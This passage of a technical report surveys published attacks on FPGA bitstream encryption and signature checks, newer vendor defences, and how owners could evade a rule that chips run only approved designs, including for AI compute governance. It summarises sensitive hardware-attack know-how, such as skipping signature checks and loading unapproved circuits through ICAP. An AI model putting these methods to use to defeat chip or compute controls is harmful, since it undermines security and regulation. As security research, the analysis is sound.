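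Klix and colleagues published their analysis tools but, by agreement with Apple and Lattice, withheld the converter and the recovered netlist. An attacker could spend months on such work if the design is valuable enough, and would need to do it only once.

### A Xilinx chip in a Russian military radio

FPGAs in military equipment are an obvious target for governments. IOActive's *Field-Programmable Chips (FPGAs) in Critical Applications* (2024) describes the Azart R-187-P1, a handheld radio that the Russian company Angstrem makes for the military. A Ukrainian serviceman had revealed that the radio contains a Spartan-6. This FPGA model is consumer-grade and sells for about $227 in the United States and as little as $8.47 on AliExpress.

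Two Azart radios can change frequency up to 20,000 times a second, which makes their signals hard to follow or locate. IOActive, a security company, wants to recover the algorithm that picks the frequencies and suspects it is in the FPGA's bitstream.

IOActive did not yet have a working radio and did not know whether the radio's bitstream was encrypted. It took apart Spartan-6 chips bought separately and photographed the area where it expected to find the key storage. It planned to extract a key but had not yet done so. Someone with a captured radio might not need to open the chip, since researchers had already recovered Spartan-6 keys by power analysis. IOActive's account shows that a military device depends on a chip with broken encryption, but not that anyone has read the device's design.

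### Why there may be no reports of real attacks

None of these accounts reports a criminal or a government breaking an FPGA's bitstream encryption in the field. Cisco knew of no malicious use of the Trust Anchor flaw, and exploiting it would not have involved breaking encryption.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because stealing a design leaves few traces. A thief can buy one unit, copy its flash memory and extract the design at home, while the victim's devices keep working. If the thief sells an exact copy, the victim might find the same bitstream in it, but only after noticing and examining the product. A competitor who recovers the algorithm, as Klix and colleagues did, can put it into a new design that contains none of the original file.

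The people most able to carry out such attacks have little reason to publish them. Karadağ and colleagues found that practical hardware reverse engineering is concentrated in national security and supply-chain assurance, partly because it needs scarce experts and sometimes equipment worth millions of dollars. Only 23 of the 187 papers they surveyed deal mainly with FPGAs. Two researchers who worked on Maggie are from Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office. This suggests official interest in the technique, but it does not show that the police have used it in an investigation.

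Tampering should be easier to detect than copying, since the altered bitstream usually stays in the device's flash memory, where an owner can compare it with a genuine one. But Cisco's routers did not check the FPGA's bitstream while in service, and Kataria and colleagues warned that an intruder could change it without detection.

Another, more reassuring explanation for the lack of reports is that attackers may seldom need to break bitstream encryption. Apple and Cisco both shipped products without it, and network intruders can often get what they want through ordinary software flaws.

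## What the newest FPGAs add, and which attacks it answers

Vendors have kept strengthening bitstream protection, even though attackers often have easier ways to get in. Some FPGAs sold in 2025 and 2026 check new kinds of signature. Several vendors have moved part of the security logic from fixed circuits into software they can update. In November 2026, AMD announced a shield against laser attacks.

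Vendors' documents describe what a feature should do, but they are weak evidence that it works. For example, Actel told its customers that nobody could read the ProASIC3's configuration, which turned out to be false.

### Signatures for a future with quantum computers

FPGA signature checks have mostly used RSA or ECDSA, a method based on elliptic curves. Both rely on calculations that ordinary computers cannot reverse in practice but a large quantum computer could.

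A toy version of RSA shows what such a computer would break. The developer multiplies two secret primes, 3 and 11, and publishes the product, 33, along with a public exponent, 3. The private exponent is 7. To sign a bitstream whose digest is 5, the developer raises 5 to the power of 7 and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. The chip checks it by cubing 14 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 5, matching the digest.

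Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate the private exponent and sign any design. A real product has 2,048 bits, and a quantum computer could factor it using only the public key, which every signed bitstream carries.

Post-quantum signatures rely on other problems, which no known quantum method solves efficiently. ML-DSA uses lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. LMS uses only a hash function. To sign one bit in the simplest hash-based scheme, a developer picks two random numbers, publishes their hashes, and later reveals the number that stands for the chosen bit. A forger would have to reverse the hash to find the other number. Each pair is safe for only one signature, so LMS combines many one-time keys under a single public value. The developer must keep a reliable record of which keys they have used.

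Altera (2026) announced on 8 September that Agilex 3 and Agilex 5 FPGAs with post-quantum secure boot were shipping. *Altera Ships ML-DSA Secure Boot on Agilex 3 and 5 FPGAs* (Ivezic, 2026) identifies the algorithm as ML-DSA. Altera's *Addressing PQC and CRA with Crypto-Agile Security in Agilex™ Devices* says that only some variants of the two families have this feature. Every Agilex family can run post-quantum algorithms as circuits in the fabric, but those circuits are part of the bitstream, so they cannot check it before it loads.

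Other vendors have made similar changes. Lattice's *Setting the Standard* (2025) introduces the MachXO5-NX TDQ, a family of FPGAs that control other parts of a system and support ML-DSA, LMS and a related hash-based method. AMD's *Spartan UltraScale+ Authentication Header* (2026) lists LMS as the only signature method on the three smallest Spartan UltraScale+ chips. Larger chips also accept ECDSA.

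Altera acknowledges that the quantum threat may be many years away. Preparing now still makes sense because FPGAs can stay in service for decades, and their owners cannot replace a signature method fixed in silicon. Quantum computers threaten AES-256 much less, so bitstream encryption does not need a new cipher.

### Why new mathematics would not have stopped the old attacks

Researchers have repeatedly broken FPGA protection without breaking the signature algorithm. The JustSTART attack, for example, ran an unsigned design by skipping the signature check. It would have worked the same way if Xilinx had used ML-DSA instead of RSA and left the rest of the engine unchanged.

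A stronger algorithm would not have helped in any of the following cases. The Zynq-7000 loader verified one copy of a table and used another. In the Zynq UltraScale+ attack of 2019, no check covered the boot header. Attackers used lasers and power measurements to recover designs and keys from chips whose ciphers worked correctly. Some products were open to attack because the developer had not burned a fuse.

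A vendor usually has to redesign the engine to add a new algorithm, and may correct such mistakes or introduce new ones in the process. In a larger redesign, the Spartan UltraScale+ replaces the dedicated configuration engine of earlier UltraScale chips with a management controller that has its own boot ROM, according to AMD's *Configuration Flow for Spartan UltraScale Plus*. Resistance to today's attacks depends more on whether the new controller checks everything in the right order than on which signature it verifies.

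### Signed and encrypted boot on Versal

AMD's *Secure Boot Flow* (2026) describes two protected boot modes for Versal chips, which combine processors, FPGA fabric and other accelerators. One mode requires an RSA or elliptic-curve signature and can add encryption. The other uses no signature, but encrypts and authenticates everything except the boot header with AES-GCM.

F-Secure's researchers were able to take over the Zynq UltraScale+ because its boot header was not authenticated. Versal still leaves the header unauthenticated in the mode without signatures, but the chip ignores any security-critical information there and uses the values in its fuses instead. This stops F-Secure's attack if AMD has correctly identified every critical field.

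Versal also has two defences against power analysis, which developers can use separately or together. One is a protocol measure, the same category as key rolling. The other is masking, which the AES circuit in the Zynq UltraScale+ lacked. A developer who chooses too many blocks per key would therefore still have masking as a defence.

At power-up, Versal's fixed circuits clear the management controller's registers and confirm that they are clear. They then hash the boot ROM and compare the result with a stored value. Starbleed relied on a register that kept a decrypted word through a reset that left the power on. AMD describes the register clearing as part of the sequence after power is applied, so it would stop a similar leak only if the chip also cleared its registers on every other kind of reset.

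Some of these protections depend on fuses. If the hash of the boot ROM is wrong, the chip by default records the error and continues, leaving later software to handle it. The developer can burn fuses that make the chip stop immediately. AMD's *Versal Authentication Support* still lists non-secure boot as an option. A chip configured for either protected mode can't return to non-secure boot.

Developers can add post-quantum signatures later in the start-up process. *Post-Quantum Signed and Encrypted Boot on AMD Versal with wolfBoot* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) describes a boot loader that verifies software with ML-DSA before running it. But this loader starts only after AMD's own platform loader, so an attacker who could forge the platform loader's signature could replace everything that follows, including the post-quantum check.

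AMD's *Versal™ Adaptive SoC* (2025) reports a cryptographic flaw in the Versal family, in which a data-routing switch could be misconfigured when the chip ran cryptographic commands after booting. This doesn't show that anyone can bypass Versal's boot checks.

### Microchip's protocol against power analysis

In Microchip's documented scheme, the chip never decrypts data that it has not authenticated, which addresses the main weakness behind both Starbleed and the chosen-block attack on the 7-series. An attacker who alters a command or invents a block should get no decrypted data to read and no decryption to measure.

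Despite the order of the checks, the scheme still uses a symmetric message authentication code, so the chip has to process every incoming file with a secret key, even a file it will reject. An attacker could send thousands of different files and measure the chip while it computes the tags. A signature check avoids this problem because it uses only a public key.

Microchip therefore licensed a protocol from the company CRI that is meant to protect the authentication key as well as the decryption key. Microchip also builds defences against power analysis into the AES and hash circuits. During decryption, the chip rearranges the key after every block and hashes it frequently.

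Changing the key often should leave an attacker with very little data for each key. Rearranging the key may not be enough, since an attacker who knew the pattern could combine measurements from many blocks. Hashing should prevent this by making the old and new keys look unrelated.

The chips also refuse unencrypted bitstreams, and they use a default key from the factory if the developer doesn't set one. Developers therefore can't leave bitstreams unencrypted, the choice that exposed UltraScale customers to JustSTART. But Microchip's tools have to produce files that a new chip accepts, so strangers with those tools can probably use the default key to load their own designs. Developers who want authenticity should set their own key.

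None of these additions has had a public adversarial test like the one Hettwer and colleagues gave key rolling on the Zynq UltraScale+. The Chypnosis experiments froze a Microchip PolarFire SoC before its alarms could respond, but they targeted data in a running design, not the bitstream protocol.

### A shield on the back of the chip

All the laser attacks reached the transistors through the back of the silicon. AMD's Versal TR devices, announced on 12 November 2026, are meant to resist such attacks.

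AMD bonds a second silicon die containing sensors over the entire back of the main chip. According to the company's press release, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, the device will not boot if someone tampers with this die or removes it. AMD says these are the first FPGA-based devices with built-in protection against attacks through the back of the chip.

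If the sensors work, the shield should stop attacks that need a running chip, because the chip would not load the design if an attacker removed the shield. Such attacks include the 2017 attack on the Kintex-7 decryptor and the Leakback CRC attack, both of which measured signals while the chip handled decrypted data.

The 2018 laser attack on battery-backed keys worked while the main power was off, so refusing to boot would not be enough to stop it. Someone who removed the shield without damaging the memory might still read the key and decrypt a copy of the bitstream on a computer. To prevent this, removing the shield would have to erase the key or destroy the memory. AMD's announcement mentions an improved key vault and a new sensor for ageing memory cells, but does not explain whether they protect a stored key when the main power is off.

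The shield alone also doesn't stop measurements that don't need the back of the chip. One Chypnosis method read frozen data by sending radio-frequency signals into the chip's power network. Versal TR adds detectors for voltage glitches, including glitches on two supply lines at once. But detection was only part of the problem in Chypnosis, because even when some alarms went off, the circuits that should have responded had already stopped.

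The new devices will support ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, a hash-based method that doesn't require a record of used keys. They also offer a "hybrid boot flow" with more than one signature algorithm. An attacker has to break both algorithms if the chip requires two valid signatures, but only the weaker one if the chip accepts either.

AMD expects to ship samples in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028 (Sugue, 2026, *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*). Customers can start designing on standard Versal chips with the same footprint, but those chips lack the shield, so researchers can't test the shield until the samples are available.

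### Decryption engines that developers can replace

Starbleed could not be patched because the decryption engine was part of the silicon. *The Unpatchable Silicon* discusses a way to make the engine replaceable, like the rest of the design. An earlier research team had built such a system on the Zynq-7000.

The chip first loads a small signed but unencrypted bitstream. This bitstream contains a decryption engine that has defences against power analysis and gets its key from a physical unclonable function. The engine then decrypts the main design and loads it into the rest of the fabric through ICAP, the internal configuration port.

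If someone breaks the engine, the developer can write a better one and send it out as a signed update. An update could also add masking or change the order in which the engine checks data. With this approach, the developer also doesn't need to store the bitstream key in battery-backed memory or fuses, which attackers may be able to read.

The signature check on the small bitstream still can't be changed, and neither can any boot ROM that carries it out, as Ender and colleagues acknowledged in 2020. The ordinary 7-series can't use the scheme because it has no signature check. Researchers later found flaws in the signed start-up process of both remaining candidates, the UltraScale chips and the Zynq-7000, but the Zynq-7000 flaw was in software that Xilinx could repair.

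Moving the decryption engine into the fabric also exposes the decrypted design to laser probing at ICAP, as AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026) confirms. Replacing the engine would not fix this, because any engine in the fabric has to send its output through ICAP.

A broken engine's signature stays valid even after the developer replaces the engine. If the old and new engines produce the same key on a given chip, an attacker could load the old one and use its flaw to decrypt the new design. To prevent this, the developer would have to revoke the old signature or make the new engine derive a different key. Revocation is harder on the Zynq-7000 because its primary key is permanent.

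Altera instead puts its replaceable protection in firmware. Every Agilex chip has a Secure Device Manager, a built-in security controller that starts from fixed ROM. The ROM checks the controller's firmware, which then authenticates and loads the FPGA design. Altera can therefore correct a mistake in the firmware's checks without using any fabric or sending the decrypted design through a port in the fabric.

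A flaw like JustSTART might be repairable on such a chip if it were in the firmware. Fixing a mistake in the ROM, or a circuit that leaks its key through power use, would still require new silicon. Altera's approach also needs protection against replay, since an owner could try to restore firmware with a known flaw.

### Proving an engine correct

Fuzzing can miss a rare sequence of commands because it is too slow to try every input. Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a design obeys a rule for every input.

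Ender and colleagues proposed it after Starbleed. For the 7-series, a suitable rule would be

□ (secret(r) → ¬readable(r))

The box means "at every moment", the arrow means "implies", and ¬ means "not". The rule therefore requires that whenever a register r holds decrypted design data, nobody outside can read it.

A model checker is a program that searches for a sequence of events that breaks such a rule. The engineers would describe the engine in simplified form and let an attacker choose any command that arrives before the tag check. The program could then find Starbleed as a short sequence of events, from the altered command to the readout after the reset.

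Engineers can use information-flow analysis, which traces labelled secret data, to look for the same problem in the circuit description itself. Some tools add labels to Verilog, a common hardware description language, while others require a new language. VeriCoq translates Verilog for the proof assistant Coq so that engineers can prove that secret data never reaches a public output, though such proofs may be impractical for large designs.

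JustSTART breaks a different rule, that a chip with the signature fuse burned must never start a design before recording a successful signature check. Proving the rule about secret data would not have revealed this flaw, because a proof covers only the rules someone thought to state.

A proof also applies only to what the model includes. A model of registers and commands can represent Starbleed, but not the radiation from an AES circuit or a laser reading an internal wire. The proof would not cover a factory test mode either if the engineers left it out of the model.

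No vendor appears to have published a formal proof of its configuration engine, but AMD's *Design Security* lists cryptographic algorithms that NIST, the US standards institute, has validated, including those in the boot ROMs of newer chips. These validations confirm that an algorithm gives the right results. The list also includes the AES and HMAC circuits of the 7-series, whose bitstream protection Starbleed defeated even though both algorithms worked correctly.

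Ender and colleagues also suggested open-source hardware, which outsiders can inspect. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, shows that such hardware can still be vulnerable. Mitard and colleagues were able to examine its masked AES circuit and alarm system, and they found that Chypnosis defeated both on an FPGA.

### Matching the defences to the attacks

| Protection | Published attacks it should stop | Public test of the protection |
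|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum signatures on Agilex, MachXO5-NX TDQ and Spartan UltraScale+ | None, since they address future forgery with quantum computers | Cryptographers have studied the algorithms, but no attack test of these boot systems is known |
| Fuse settings that override the boot header on Versal | The 2019 boot-header attack on the Zynq UltraScale+ | None known |
| Masking and protocol defences on Versal | Power analysis like that used on the Virtex chips and the 7-series | Key rolling resisted full key recovery on the Zynq UltraScale+, but no test on Versal is known |
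| Microchip's authentication before decryption | Starbleed and the chosen-block attack on the 7-series | None known |
| Updatable firmware on Agilex | None in advance, but it allows repair of flaws in the firmware | None known |
| Protection die on Versal TR | Laser attacks on a running chip | Not possible before samples arrive |
| Decryption engine in the fabric | Starbleed, and power analysis if the engine has good defences | A laser can read decrypted data at ICAP on the Artix-7 |

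The lack of published breaks is weak evidence that the newest products are secure, because flaws can take years to come to light. Actel launched the ProASIC3 in 2005, and Skorobogatov and Woods published their attack seven years later. The mistake in the Zynq-7000 loader lasted for more than ten years, even though its source code was public. In early December 2026, Altera's September announcement was only three months old.

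Researchers may also have less public documentation to work from than they had for Starbleed, which public manuals helped reveal. AMD releases the Versal security manual only under a non-disclosure agreement, and Altera offers some of its security information on the same terms. Secrecy can delay attackers too, as it did with Altera's Stratix chips, but the Bochum group eventually recovered the Stratix encryption scheme from the design software.

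## Which attacks would defeat a rule that only signed designs may run

Suppose a government decides that certain FPGAs may run only designs it has approved. An authority, or a vendor acting for it, examines each design and signs the acceptable ones with a private key. Every chip under the rule holds the matching public key and refuses all other designs, even when its owner objects. For a design d with signature s, the chip must obey

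run(d) → Verify(K, d, s) = valid

K is the authority's public key, and the arrow means "implies". The rule forbids only running a design without a valid signature. An owner who damages a chip so badly that it runs nothing has not broken the rule.

The rule depends on authenticity, so it would still hold if the authority published every design it approved, as the company in Drimer's voting-machine example does. An owner who decrypts an approved bitstream learns how the design works, and perhaps where it has a bug, but the chip still won't run an unapproved design.

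### Comparing the published attacks

Most published attacks broke confidentiality. They threaten the rule only if the stolen information lets the attacker make a bitstream that the chip accepts. The third column of the table assumes that the chip refuses unprotected bitstreams, since otherwise an attacker could load one directly.

| Attack | What the attacker obtained | Could the attacker then load a new design? | Physical access needed? | Repair without a new chip |
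|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and radiation measurements on Virtex, Stratix, Spartan-6 and 7-series chips (2011–2016) | The encryption key | Yes | Yes | None |
| Hidden test mode in the ProASIC3 (2012) | The design, and write access to locked settings | Yes | Yes, to find the key; afterwards only access to JTAG | None |
| Laser probing of the Kintex-7 decryptor (2017) | The design | In theory, but slowly | Yes | None |
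| Laser heating of the UltraScale key memory (2018) | The stored AES key | Yes, unless the key is scrambled or the chip enforces signatures | Yes | None |
| Unchecked boot header on the Zynq UltraScale+ (2019) | Control of the processor that loads the design | Yes | Only write access to the boot memory | None, but signed boot avoids the flaw |
| Altered bitstream in a Cisco router (2019) | Write access to a bitstream without authentication | Yes | No | Partial: Cisco fixed the update code, but the FPGA still cannot check its bitstream |
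| Starbleed on the 7-series (2020) | The design and a decryption oracle | Yes | Not if a networked processor can reach a configuration port | None |
| Power analysis of the Zynq UltraScale+ with key rolling (2021) | Information about 8 of the key's 32 bytes | No | Yes | Safe settings |
| Attacks on UltraScale encryption and authentication (2022) | Decrypted data, or acceptance of a weaker check | Only under unsafe settings | Only access to the bitstream or a port | Safe settings |
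| Zynq-7000 loader that reads a table twice (2024) | Unsigned software on the processor | Yes, in principle | Yes | Patched loader |
| JustSTART on UltraScale chips (2024) | A way to skip the signature check | Yes, unless the chip also enforces encryption | Only access to the bitstream memory or a port | Enforced encryption |
| Chypnosis (2025) | Data and keys in a running design | Not directly | Yes | A clock monitor in the design |
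| Laser probing of the 7-series error check and ICAP (2026) | Decrypted designs | No | Yes | None |

The need for physical access and the available repairs would do little to protect this rule, because owners have access to their own chips and can decline to install the repairs. In its bulletin on laser probing of ICAP, AMD tells customers to assume that its confidentiality guarantees don't cover attackers who have physical possession of a 7-series chip.

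### Stolen keys and skipped checks

In every case where stolen secrets let an attacker load a new design, the chip used symmetric authentication or none at all. Ender and colleagues showed with Starbleed that a decryption oracle was enough to load a new design.

A regulator that relied on symmetric keys in 100,000 chips would have to choose between one shared key and a separate key for each chip. Extracting the shared key from one chip would expose it for all of them, while separate keys would require 100,000 versions of each approved design.

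Signatures avoid this choice, and none of the attacks in the table forged one. The attacks on chips that check signatures exploited the logic around the check, as JustSTART and the Zynq-7000 attack did, or unsafe settings, as in *A Cautionary Note on Protecting Xilinx' UltraScale(+) Bitstream Encryption and Authentication Engine*.

For a regulator, a logic flaw can be worse than a stolen key. If every chip has its own key, each owner needs laboratory equipment to extract it. With a flaw like JustSTART, one person could publish altered bitstreams that run on every vulnerable chip of the same model, and other owners would only have to load them.

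The record of attacks on signatures is also shorter, because older FPGA families did not have them. An owner might try to disturb a chip's power supply during the signature check to make the chip skip the check or get the wrong result. No attack in the table did this to an FPGA, but AMD thought the danger real enough to add voltage-glitch detectors to its Versal TR chips.

### Who sets the keys today

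Even a flawless signature check has no effect until someone enables it, and at present that is usually the customer. UltraScale chips accept unsigned designs by default. In its table of recommended fuse settings, Xilinx says that whether to enforce signatures depends on the customer's security requirements.

Chips from Efinix, a smaller FPGA vendor, work the same way. According to Efinix's *Securing Bitstreams*, a chip requires signed bitstreams after the user burns a key into its fuses. Users can burn the encryption and signature fuses in any order, or only some of them, according to Efinix's *Workflow for Using Security Features*.

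Microchip's chips are stricter in that they refuse unencrypted bitstreams from the start. But outsiders can probably encrypt bitstreams with the factory default key, so this does not restrict whose designs can run.

To comply with the rule, Microchip would have to replace the default key with one that only the authority can use. But its documented check is symmetric, so every chip would then contain a secret that can be used to approve designs. A new generation of chips with a signature check would avoid that.

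### What would have to change at the factory

Before the owner receives the chip, the vendor would have to burn fuses to store a hash of the authority's public key and permanently require signatures. On UltraScale chips, the vendor would also have to enforce encryption to block the JustSTART attack.

Part of this process already exists. Xilinx offers to burn fuses at its own test facility for customers who order medium to high volumes with uniform settings, and the distributor Avnet does the same for smaller orders. A regulator would in effect make this optional service compulsory and choose the settings.

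#### Fuses that the owner can still burn

An unburned fuse reads as 0 and a burned one as 1, and nobody can turn a 1 back into a 0. But an owner may be able to burn more fuses unless the factory locks them.

Burning more fuses could let someone replace a symmetric key with one they know. *Silicon Heist*, a study of rented FPGAs by Klix, Hahn and colleagues, mentions that someone locked out of their own chip could burn every remaining fuse in its AES key. If a four-bit key were 0110, burning the other two fuses would make it 1111. The owner could then encrypt designs with the new key without ever having learned the old one.

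The same trick fails against the hash of a public key. On UltraScale chips, this hash has 384 bits, about 192 of which will normally be 1. To substitute their own key pair, the owner would have to find a public key whose hash has a 1 in all of those places. The chance that a random key fits is

(1/2)¹⁹² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁸

The owner could still spoil the hash and make the chip useless, which the rule allows.

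A blank hash register offers no such protection, because it contains only 0s and an attacker can write any hash to it. This allows the takeover of unused key storage that AMD warned about in 2022. To prevent that takeover, the factory would have to fill or lock every place where a chip can store a key, including those the rule does not use.

#### Side effects for honest customers

UltraScale FPGAs can store only one public-key hash. If that were the hash of the authority's key, a manufacturer could no longer protect its products with its own signing key. An intruder could then replace the design in somebody else's device with any other approved design for that model. To prevent this, a chip would have to require two signatures, one from the authority and one from the product's manufacturer.

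On UltraScale chips the signature covers the encrypted file, so two customers with different encryption keys would need separately signed files even for the same design. The authority would also have to do the encryption or obtain the key, since otherwise it could not tell what it was signing.

Customers who don't need secrecy could all use a published AES key, since AMD's remedy for JustSTART does not depend on keeping the key secret.

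The vendor would also have to change how it tests returned chips, because its test bitstreams will not load on locked ones. The authority could sign those bitstreams, but would have to be sure that nobody could use them to load other circuits. Xilinx recommends leaving its factory test access enabled. Given what Skorobogatov and Woods found in the ProASIC3, a regulator would want to know what that access allows.

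Engineers compile a design many times before it works, and each version is a new bitstream. The authority would have to sign test versions quickly or let developers use unlocked chips, which some owners could buy or divert. Chips already sold without the fuses burned would remain unlocked.

### Loading new circuits after a signed start

Even with the fuses set correctly, an engine may check signatures only when the chip starts. A running design can load new circuits through ICAP, the internal configuration port.

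AMD's documentation confirms that some of its chips have this gap. AMD's *System Design for Configuring an FPGA* (2023) describes ICAP as a "trusted port". On Virtex and Kintex devices, the engine can authenticate the initial full bitstream but not later partial bitstreams. According to Xilinx, the fuse that requires signatures on UltraScale chips covers only the external configuration ports.

Some of the documents appear to contradict this. The same application note says that developers cannot combine RSA authentication with partial reconfiguration, and AMD's *DPA Solution Comparison* (2025) lists partial reconfiguration among the features that this mode does not fully support. Ender and colleagues cite another Xilinx document, which says more specifically that after a signed start, the chip allows partial reconfiguration only through ICAP and only with bitstreams that are neither encrypted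 nor authenticated.

The statements are consistent if the engine cannot check signatures on partial bitstreams and therefore blocks them at the external ports but accepts them at the internal port. They describe how AMD intends the chips to behave, which is weaker evidence than a published test on a chip with its signature fuse burned.

The new circuits can take up most of the chip, so an approved design could be little more than a loader for unapproved ones. Xillybus (2022), a company that sells communication circuits for FPGAs, explains how to use ICAP to replace a design from a computer. It says that on UltraScale and later devices, this method can reprogram virtually the entire FPGA except for the computer connection, the company's own circuit and the reconfiguration logic.

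#### An approval system that failed

Amazon Web Services (AWS) already runs something close to an approval system for its rented FPGAs. Customers submit a design, and AWS checks it for forbidden circuits, then generates the bitstream and loads it onto the FPGA itself, so customers never handle the bitstream. AWS also monitors the chip's power use and temperature while the design runs.

Klix and colleagues got around these checks with an ordinary customer account, which requires only an email address and a credit card. They submitted a design that connected to ICAP, and the AWS checks did not reject it. According to AMD's documentation, ICAP must stay in the permanent part of a design, which on these chips belongs to AWS.

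Each of the FPGAs consists of three pieces of silicon in one package, each with its own configuration engine and ICAP. AWS's permanent circuitry occupied parts of two pieces. The researchers used the ICAP on the third, which gave them control over only that piece.

The researchers used this port to load a ring oscillator made from 15 look-up tables, showing that they could load a circuit AWS would have rejected. Theirs was harmless, but AWS forbids ring oscillators because large numbers of them can waste enough power to shut down or damage a chip.

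They then used ICAP to activate an internal JTAG port, which the AWS checks do block. This let them read the fuses on that die, except the AES key, which is unreadable. One fuse register holds a unique serial number that AWS hides from its customers.

The internal port can also burn fuses, which would let an attacker store their own keys, make the chip accept only bitstreams made with those keys, and demand a ransom from AWS. This was possible because the key fuses were still available, so the experiment does not show what would happen on a chip that already enforced an authority's signatures. It still demonstrates that an examiner can approve a design that later loads something forbidden. The design AWS examined did not contain the oscillator, so inspecting the submitted file could not have revealed it.

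#### Closing the gap

The authority could refuse to sign any design that connects to ICAP or the internal JTAG port. AWS could have stopped this attack by adding ICAP to its list of forbidden elements. But a complete ban would cause problems for products that rely on partial reconfiguration. AWS, for example, uses ICAP to switch between customers' designs.

Another option is for the authority to approve a loader that verifies a signature on each partial bitstream before passing it to ICAP. AMD notes that a design can inspect the file on its way there. The loader would have to store the whole file and finish the check before passing any of it on. AMD's *Partial BIT File Integrity* warns that the engine detects errors only after loading a partial bitstream, when a corrupt circuit may already be active.

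The rule also fails if the loader decrypts designs without verifying signatures. In an example from AMD's *Asymmetric Key Encryption*, the first design generates a key pair and sends the public key to a computer, which uses it to encrypt a partial bitstream. The FPGA then decrypts the bitstream and loads it through ICAP. This keeps the design secret in transit, but anyone who has the public key can encrypt their own circuit. To enforce the rule, the loader would need to hold the authority's public key and use it to verify signatures.

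Other chips check partial bitstreams themselves. Once the owner of Intel's Stratix 10 has installed a root key, a partial bitstream must carry a valid signature and match the design already running, according to Intel (2023). According to another version of Intel's guide, the chip halts the operation if the file is unsigned. AMD's *Configuration Solutions for Versal Devices* (2023) likewise describes authentication before the controller programs a new image. A regulator could therefore close this gap by choosing suitable chips, if their checks work as documented.

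### Approved designs that can run any program

The second limit is that a signature identifies the design that is running but doesn't restrict what that design does, and some designs can do almost anything. This limit would remain even if a chip checked every circuit it loaded.

Suppose an approved design contains a four-bit memory that software can rewrite. Two input signals select one of the four bits as the output. The circuit is an AND gate if the memory holds 0001, an OR gate if it holds 0111, and an exclusive-or gate if it holds 0110. The memory can hold 2⁴ = 16 patterns, so the design can compute any logic function of two inputs. The signature remains valid for all 16 because rewriting the memory does not change the bitstream.

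This circuit works like one of the fabric's own look-up tables. A design with many such circuits and switchable wiring between them would be a small FPGA inside the FPGA. It would be slower and hold less logic than the real one, but its owner could reconfigure it without asking the authority.

Processors present the same problem. Xilinx (2020) describes a design that includes MicroBlaze, a general-purpose processor that developers can build in the FPGA's fabric. If such a processor fetches its program from memory outside the bitstream, the bitstream's signature does not cover that program. Similarly, a signed accelerator that multiplies matrices can process weather data or images.

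The design in Xilinx's example uses its processor to program the chip's own keys and fuses through the internal JTAG port. An authority that approved such a design would have to make sure the factory had already locked every setting the rule depends on.

The authority could sign only designs with a fixed function, but that would exclude many ordinary products. It could instead require every approved processor to check signatures on its software. It would then have to examine programs as well as circuits, and an approved interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs, could still run a script that nobody had approved.

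A signature fixes the size and speed of the approved circuit. A design with 1,000 multipliers, each completing 200 million multiplications a second, cannot exceed 200 billion multiplications a second, whatever software it runs. The authority could therefore use signatures to limit how much a design can compute, but would need another method to control what people compute with it.

### Withdrawing approval

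The authority will sometimes discover a flaw in a design it has already signed. The chip then needs a way to reject the old file, or an attacker could replay it.

UltraScale FPGAs store a single permanent hash, and AMD lists no way to maintain keys in the field when a chip uses signatures. Xilinx's *Use Secure Boot Features to Protect Your Design* does list key revocation among the features of the Zynq UltraScale+. According to Xilinx, this chip uses a primary and a secondary key pair, and developers can revoke a secondary key without replacing the chip.

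If the authority had signed 500 designs with one secondary key, revoking that key to withdraw one design would also disable the other 499 until the authority signed them again. Using more keys would reduce this problem, but each chip's fuses can record only a limited number of revocations.

Revocation also has to reach the chip. An owner who wants to keep using the old design can disconnect the device from the network and refuse any update that would burn the revocation fuse. The authority could issue approvals that expire, but the chip would need a clock that its owner could not stop or set back.

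## Whether signed bitstreams can still help to govern hardware

A rule that only signed designs may run could be worth having even if some owners get around it. Its value depends on how many owners can do so and how much money and effort it takes.

### Owners with time and spare chips

An owner can practise on spare chips, unlike a thief with one stolen device. If the chip resists every known attack, the owner can keep it until somebody publishes a new attack.

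Vendors do not promise to stop such a person. In a February 2026 bulletin, AMD called the laser attack on the 7-series error check "outside of the threat model" for those chips. In that bulletin and a later one on laser probing of the internal port, ICAP, AMD advises customers to keep systems closed except for maintenance by authorised staff. That advice is sensible for a customer who wants to protect a design, but under a signing rule the chip has to resist the customer, who also decides which staff may open the case.

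Both bulletins concern attacks that reveal designs, and the rule could still work if designs were revealed. The bulletins show that a regulator can't assume a vendor built its chips to resist attacks by their owners, but they don't show that owners can defeat the signature checks on AMD's newer chips.

The problem is worse because FPGAs can stay in use for decades. According to Ender and colleagues, Xilinx had about half of the FPGA market in 2018, and the 7-series supplied about 35 percent of its revenue. By those figures, roughly a sixth of all spending on FPGAs that year went to a family with an unpatchable flaw.

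The 7-series has no signature check, so a rule requiring signed bitstreams could apply only to other chips. Someone who wanted an unrestricted FPGA could buy an old one. This would matter less if a forbidden design needed the speed or size of a newer chip.

### What an imperfect check can do

Most owners do not have a laboratory or a team of researchers. Without a signing rule, an owner can compile a forbidden design with the vendor's software and load it in minutes. A signing rule means the owner must first find or buy a way around the check, and could not easily claim afterwards to have done so by mistake.

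The risk of detection matters most for companies with something to lose. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider how companies might evade controls on AI accelerators, the specialised processors used to train and run AI models. They expect a company under domestic regulation to cheat only if it thinks it can avoid detection. Fear of whistleblowers would limit the scheme to a few trusted employees. If inspectors might look for tampering, the company could alter only a few devices, which it might then report as lost.

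Their example of a larger deception is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped make changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed. The case shows the risk of relying too heavily on whistleblowers.

Supporters of hardware controls also argue that laboratory attacks do not scale. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. On this view, an imperfect control can still succeed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly argues for firmware that locks smuggled AI chips, with the aim of reducing how many of them work.

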